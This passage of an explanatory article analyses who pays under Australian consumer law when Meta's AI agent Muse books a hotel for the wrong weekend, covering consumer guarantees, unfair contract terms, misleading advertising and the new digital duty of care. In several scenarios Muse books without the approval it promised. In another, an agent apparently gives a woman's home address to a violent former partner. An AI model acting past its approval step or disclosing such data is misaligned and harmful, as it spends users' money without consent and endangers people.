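| Someone took over her account | Should succeed unless her own conduct misled the hotel | Should succeed, though she may owe up to A$150 if the payment needed a passcode, or more if she broke the code's security rules or delayed reporting | Mostly the hotel or the bank |

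## When Meta can be made to pay

If the renovator approved the booking for the wrong weekend, she probably can't get her A$640 back from the hotel or her bank, even if the approval request left out the dates. She could still claim against Meta, whose product entered the dates. She accepted Meta's terms when she signed up, but Australian law gives consumers some rights that no contract can take away.

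### What the terms can decide

The terms of online services commonly make users responsible for whatever happens in their accounts, cap the company's liability, and choose the law and courts of the company's home country. If these clauses were fully effective, the renovator would be unlikely to recover anything.

Meta has already changed Muse's terms once under pressure from a regulator. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, held talks with Meta for several weeks before the UK launch. In a statement on launch day, the CMA (2026) said Meta had made the terms fairer for consumers and that discussions were continuing. The CMA didn't specify which clauses had changed, as Radar Digital pointed out in *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026).

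The CMA expects the terms of companies that offer AI agents to match their marketing and hold no "surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies". By that standard, Meta would struggle to justify promoting Muse as a way to hand over holiday booking while making users pay for every booking error.

Australians may not have the same improved terms. Meta launched Muse in Australia six days before launching it in the UK, and the CMA's statement covers only British consumers. The ACCC does not appear to have announced similar talks.

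American users depend more on the wording of their contract. Since the US Supreme Court's decision in *AT&T Mobility v Concepcion* (2011), courts there have generally enforced clauses that send consumers to private arbitration and stop them from joining class actions. An Australian court would first ask whether such a clause was fair.

### Whether the Australian Consumer Law binds Meta

Two cases make it hard for Meta to argue that the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) doesn't apply to an American company.

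The first involved Valve, the American company that runs the online game store Steam. Valve's terms told customers they had no right to refunds and chose the law of Washington State. The company had no office in Australia, but it had servers there and about 2.2 million Australian accounts. The Federal Court held in 2016 that the ACL's consumer guarantees applied anyway. It later fined Valve A$3 million for misleading customers about their rights, and Valve lost its appeal. Even if Muse's terms choose Californian law, the renovator should still have her guarantees.

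In *Karpik v Carnival* (2023), passengers sued over a COVID-19 outbreak on the cruise ship Ruby Princess. One of them, a Canadian, had booked under American terms that barred class actions. The High Court held that the ACL's rules on unfair terms applied to his contract even though he had made it overseas, because Carnival carried on business in Australia. It also held that the class action ban was unfair and therefore void.

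The renovator's connection to Australia is much stronger than his. She signed up in Brisbane for a product that Meta promoted to Australians.

### What Meta guarantees

The ACL automatically gives buyers rights called consumer guarantees. One of these, in section 60, requires a business to supply services with due care and skill. A human travel agent who wrote 19 February when a customer asked for the 12th would clearly breach that guarantee.

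How a court would apply that test to software is less clear. It could compare Muse's work on the errand with the travel agent's, or it could ask whether Meta took reasonable care in designing, testing and monitoring Muse. The second approach would make the renovator's case much harder, because a carefully built AI model can still get a date wrong. She would need evidence about Meta's engineering, and getting it would cost far more than the hotel room.

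Section 61 may suit the renovator better because she wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If a consumer tells the supplier what result they want, the services must be of a standard that could reasonably be expected to achieve it. The renovator said she wanted a room on 12 and 13 February.

Meta could object that the customer acquired Muse when she opened her account and mentioned the hotel only later, to a piece of software. She could answer that each errand is a new service and that Meta built the chat to receive such requests. Even if a court rejected that answer, signing up for an agent that makes bookings implies wanting it to book the right dates.

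The other, more serious objection is that section 61 gives no protection if it was unreasonable for the consumer to rely on the supplier's skill or judgment. Meta could point to its warning that Muse may make mistakes and argue that nobody should rely on its dates without checking them. But a warning can't reasonably excuse every failure of a product designed to do people's work for them. A court might expect the renovator to check the dates on an approval request, but could hardly expect her to check dates that Muse never showed her.

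Meta probably couldn't avoid liability by blaming Muse. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages. The decision doesn't bind Australian courts, and it concerned a chatbot describing Air Canada's own policy, whereas Muse deals with other companies' products.

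### Users who pay nothing

The guarantees very likely cover the free version of Muse. The ACL defines supplying services to include providing or granting them, and it doesn't require a price. Meta also supplies Muse as part of its business, as the guarantees require.

The ACL treats computer software as goods and defines the supply of goods in terms of sale, exchange, lease or hire, so Meta might argue that the free Muse app on someone's phone falls outside the guarantees for goods. That shouldn't matter much in the hotel example, since the mistake came from a service that Meta runs on its own computers.

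A free user has no subscription fee to recover, but the ACL also lets consumers claim for reasonably foreseeable losses caused by a breach. A wasted hotel payment is an obvious result of booking the wrong weekend.

### Clauses that may not work

Section 64 voids any term that excludes, restricts or modifies a consumer guarantee. Another section lets businesses limit their liability for some services, but not for those that people ordinarily buy for personal or household use. Most Muse users would be buying services for that kind of use.

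The unfair-terms rules in sections 23 to 25 go further because they don't depend on a guarantee. They apply to standard-form contracts, which a company writes and customers must accept or reject as a whole. A term is unfair if it causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights, would harm the consumer if the company relied on it, and isn't reasonably necessary to protect the company's legitimate interests. The company must prove that it needs the term. The court also considers whether the term is easy to find and understand, and how it fits with the rest of the contract.

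Companies have had more reason to fix such terms since 9 November 2023, when courts gained the power to impose penalties for them. Before then, a court could only declare a term void, so a company risked little by leaving it in the contract.

The table applies these rules to clauses that are common in the terms of online services. Muse's terms may be worded differently.

| Type of clause | Likely effect in Australia |
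|---|---|
| The company isn't liable for the software's mistakes | Void to the extent that it excludes a consumer guarantee |
| Compensation can't exceed the fees the user has paid | Void for guarantee claims; for a free user, it would reduce compensation to nothing |
| The user is responsible for purchases they approve | Reasonable as a rule between the user and the shop, but it can't remove the user's guarantees against the company |
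| The user is responsible for every purchase, approved or not | Probably unfair if the company promises to ask first |
| The law of another country applies | Doesn't displace the guarantees |
| The user can't join a class action | Vulnerable after *Karpik*, though the court would consider the whole contract |
| The company can change the terms whenever it likes | Vulnerable, particularly if users get no notice |

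Meta has a legitimate interest in limiting some claims. If someone told Muse to buy shares and the price fell, it would be harsh to make Meta cover the loss just because its software placed the order. A clause making users bear the ordinary risk of their own decisions would probably be fair. The hotel booking is different because the renovator made the right decision and Muse failed to carry it out.

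### How much she could recover

Damages should put the renovator where she would have been if Muse had done the job properly. Suppose the only similar room left for the right weekend costs A$760. She would then pay A$1,400 in total for a stay that should have cost A$640, so her loss would be A$760. If the bank refunded the first booking, her loss would fall to A$120. She couldn't recover the same money from both the bank and Meta.

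She must also take reasonable steps to limit her loss. If the hotel offered to move the booking for A$50 and she refused, Meta could fairly argue that it owed her no more than A$50.

She might also want compensation for a spoiled weekend. In *Moore v Scenic Tours* (2020), the High Court held that a passenger could claim for disappointment after floods turned his European river cruise largely into a bus tour. But a court would probably award the renovator little or nothing for disappointment, because Meta, unlike Scenic, supplied a booking tool rather than the holiday itself, and she mainly wanted to get away from the dust.

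### The four bookings

Her claim against Meta is weakest if the approval request showed the wrong dates, because Meta then gave her a clear chance to correct Muse's mistake. A court could find that the approval step made the service reasonably fit for making bookings, or that her carelessness caused most of the loss. She would have a better argument if the request made the dates hard to notice beneath a large "Allow" button, or if Muse had just told her in the chat that it had found a room for the 12th. Otherwise she would probably recover only part of the money, if any.

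If the request left out the dates, she has a good claim. Meta decides what the request shows, and a careful designer would surely include the dates of a non-refundable hotel booking. The omission would also be easier to prove than carelessness in an AI model, because anyone could see it by looking at the request. Meta could still argue that she should have asked, and a court might reduce her damages for that. Even so, the ACL could make the most difference here, since she would otherwise probably lose the whole A$640.

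The claim is also strong if Muse booked without asking, because an agent that skips its own approval step is hardly fit for the job. Meta would check whether she had already given Muse standing permission, as Matt Robb had done in Toronto. If she had, the dispute would depend on the wording of the permission screen. If she hadn't, the bank might already have refunded her, leaving only the extra cost of another room to claim from Meta.

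If someone takes over her account, Meta's liability depends on how the intruder got in. If she had used the same password on another website and a thief stole it there, Meta could say that its service worked properly. She would have a better case if the thief exploited a flaw that Meta knew about and had failed to fix. The urgent security work before the American launch would then be relevant, although she would have to show that one of the flaws that prompted it led to her loss. Her bank should refund most of an unauthorised payment, so she might be claiming as little as A$150 from Meta.

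### When Meta's claims would be misleading

The renovator may also have a claim based on what Meta told her about Muse. Section 18 of the ACL prohibits business conduct that misleads people or is likely to. She wouldn't have to show that Meta meant to mislead her, but to recover money she would have to show that its conduct caused her loss.

Kantra quoted Meta as calling Muse "a secure, private personal AI agent" at the American launch. A court would ask how an ordinary user would understand such a claim. One successful attack wouldn't make it false, because "secure" doesn't mean that nobody could ever break in. But the claim could be misleading if Meta repeated it to Australians while knowing of serious flaws it hadn't fixed.

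Meta's use of the word "private" is harder to defend, because many people might take it to mean that Meta can't read their data. At the Australian launch, only company policy stopped staff from doing so. David Singleton publicly admitted this, which helps Meta, but his remark to American reporters does little to inform an Australian who saw only an advertisement.

The promise of approval is more specific, so it is easier to test. It is partly a promise about how Muse will behave, and under the ACL such a promise counts as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for it. Meta would have to produce some evidence of those grounds, such as test results. One unapproved booking wouldn't prove that Meta lacked reasonable grounds, but internal reports showing that Muse regularly skipped the approval step might.

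Meta could also mislead Australians by advertising protection they don't have. Relevant Audience's *Meta launches Muse, an AI agent that books, fills forms and buys* reported that Meta called Muse the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections. An Australian who bought something after seeing that claim could have a good case against Meta if the cover wasn't available in Australia. This argument probably wouldn't help the renovator, because cover for lost or damaged goods has little to do with hotel dates.

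In July 2023 Australia's Federal Court ordered two Meta subsidiaries, Onavo Inc and Facebook Israel, to pay A$10 million each over a free app called Onavo Protect. Its owners promoted the app as a way to keep users' data safe, but its store listings did not adequately disclose that it sent information about users' activity on their phones to Facebook, which used it for market research and other purposes. Australians installed the app more than 270,000 times in 2016 and 2017.

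The Onavo case shows that a company can face a large penalty over a free product and can't rely on people finding the truth in a long privacy policy. It doesn't show that Meta has misled anyone about Muse. The A$20 million went to the government, so a similar penalty over Muse wouldn't repay the renovator.

A case against Google is closer to the problem of confusing permissions. In 2021, the Federal Court found that Google had misled some Android users, who could turn off Location History without realising that another setting still let the company collect their location. Google later paid a A$60 million penalty. Muse's ability to read Signal messages through a phone's notifications raises a similar issue. If Meta's screens led people to believe that Muse could read only the apps they had connected, those screens could be misleading even if every permission worked as Meta intended.

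### What to keep and where to complain

The outcome of the renovator's claim could depend on a screen that she saw for a few seconds. She should keep:

- her original request, with the dates she asked for
- a screenshot of the approval request, if there was one
- Muse's activity log and her permission settings at the time
- the hotel's confirmation and refund terms
- receipts for any replacement room
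- her messages to the hotel, the bank and Meta

The approval request is the most important item in the first two cases and probably the easiest to lose. The activity log may show that she tapped "allow" but not exactly what was on the screen. Few people will take a screenshot before approving a non-refundable booking, but doing so would be wise.

She should complain to Meta in writing, say she is relying on the consumer guarantees, and ask for a specific amount. If Meta refuses, the Queensland Office of Fair Trading can try to negotiate a settlement but can't order a refund. The ACCC doesn't resolve individual disputes, although complaints can help it spot a pattern. AFCA could deal with her bank but probably not with Meta. A complaint to the OAIC would make sense only if Muse had also mishandled her personal information.

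Her remaining option is the Queensland Civil and Administrative Tribunal, which can decide small consumer claims of up to A$25,000 without the expense of an ordinary court case. She would have to identify which Meta company supplies Muse to Australians. If it is the American parent, serving documents and enforcing an order could take more effort than A$640 is worth. Meta might pay her rather than risk a ruling that other users could cite.

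If the same fault affected many people, a class action would spread the cost among them. The renovator could join other users whose approval requests had left out the dates, since they would all need to prove the same design fault. A ban on class actions could therefore matter more to users than a cap on damages. People whose bookings went wrong for unrelated reasons would have much less in common.

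The ACCC could also sue Meta. It could ask the court for penalties, orders to stop misleading advertising or a declaration that a contract term is void. It has better access to evidence than an individual customer because it can compel companies to hand over documents. But it chooses its cases, and a few wrong hotel bookings are unlikely to be a priority unless they point to a wider fault.

### Treasury's review and unfair trading

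In October 2024, Treasury released a discussion paper to begin a review of whether the ACL could cope with AI. In its final report a year later, it found the law broadly able to deal with AI products but identified points that could be clearer, including when software counts as a good and when as a service. In the hotel example, the guarantees seem broad enough to cover the renovator's loss, but she would have to argue about how they apply to an AI agent.

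Agents have since become a separate item on the government's agenda. In July 2026, ministers said they would assess options in consumer law for dealing with "agentic commerce" (Carolino, 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*). Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister responsible for competition, is leading that work. In the announcement, the government committed only to assessing options and didn't propose a rule on who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

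A useful rule would require each approval request to show the seller, item, date, total price and refund terms. This would cost companies like Meta fairly little and make it much easier to tell whether the user or the product was at fault. Making the AI company liable for every mistake would be simpler for users, but it could discourage companies from letting agents buy anything expensive, and people would have less reason to check what they approve.

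The government also committed in October 2024 to a broader reform, a ban on unfair trading practices. These are practices that unreasonably manipulate or distort people's decisions, even if they don't mislead anyone, such as making subscriptions deliberately hard to cancel. Consumer ministers from around the country agreed on the reform in November 2025.

Such a ban could matter for Muse if Meta used the agent's information about people, such as when they respond best to a nudge, to push them into buying things. But it would do little for the renovator, because nobody manipulated her into choosing the wrong weekend. It also couldn't help with anything Meta did before the ban took effect.

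### The digital duty of care

Parliament passed the final version of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) on 25 November, a week after Muse launched in Australia. A draft had been open for comment from 8 to 22 September. The law requires online services to protect users from serious harm, and companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 5% of global revenue (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*).

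It also gives people a right to sue. Both the duty and this right start 12 months after Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law, according to Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026). That means neither can start before late November 2027, nine months after the renovator's trip.

Muse probably falls within the law, which covers services that use AI to generate material over an internet connection, but losing A$640 to a booking for the wrong weekend probably isn't serious enough to count. The duty requires services to protect people from "seriously harmful material and conduct" (quoted in The Point, *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?*, 2026). Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026) gives threats of violence and rape as examples, along with behaviour that could cause significant harm.

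Called It, citing the communications department, reports that services must also make sure their own features don't cause harm, and that people can sue for "loss or damage". The renovator could argue that those words, read alone, include financial loss. But the right to sue depends on a breach of the duty, and a court would probably interpret the reference to features as part of a law about online safety. Someone who proved a serious breach might recover the resulting financial losses, which is different from suing over a bad booking.

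She would face other difficulties even if the duty did cover her loss. Called It relays a reading of the bill by the news site CryptoSlate, under which a claimant must show that the breach substantially contributed to their harm. According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, a single harmful interaction doesn't by itself prove a breach. The ACL suits her better because it already applies and doesn't require serious harm.

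The duty could matter more for a mistake like the one in Toronto. If Muse gave a woman's home address to a violent former partner pretending to buy her keyboard, the harm could be very serious, and she might have a claim if Meta had failed to take proper precautions. A court could award damages for emotional distress as well as financial loss.

Meta may still have to account for smaller mistakes in its safety planning. Under the September draft, a company's risk assessment had to cover "all reasonably foreseeable risks", including those outside the duty itself, according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care*. If the final law kept that wording, Meta might have to consider how often Muse books or buys the wrong thing. Meta could then improve the approval request, but the renovator wouldn't gain a right to her A$640.
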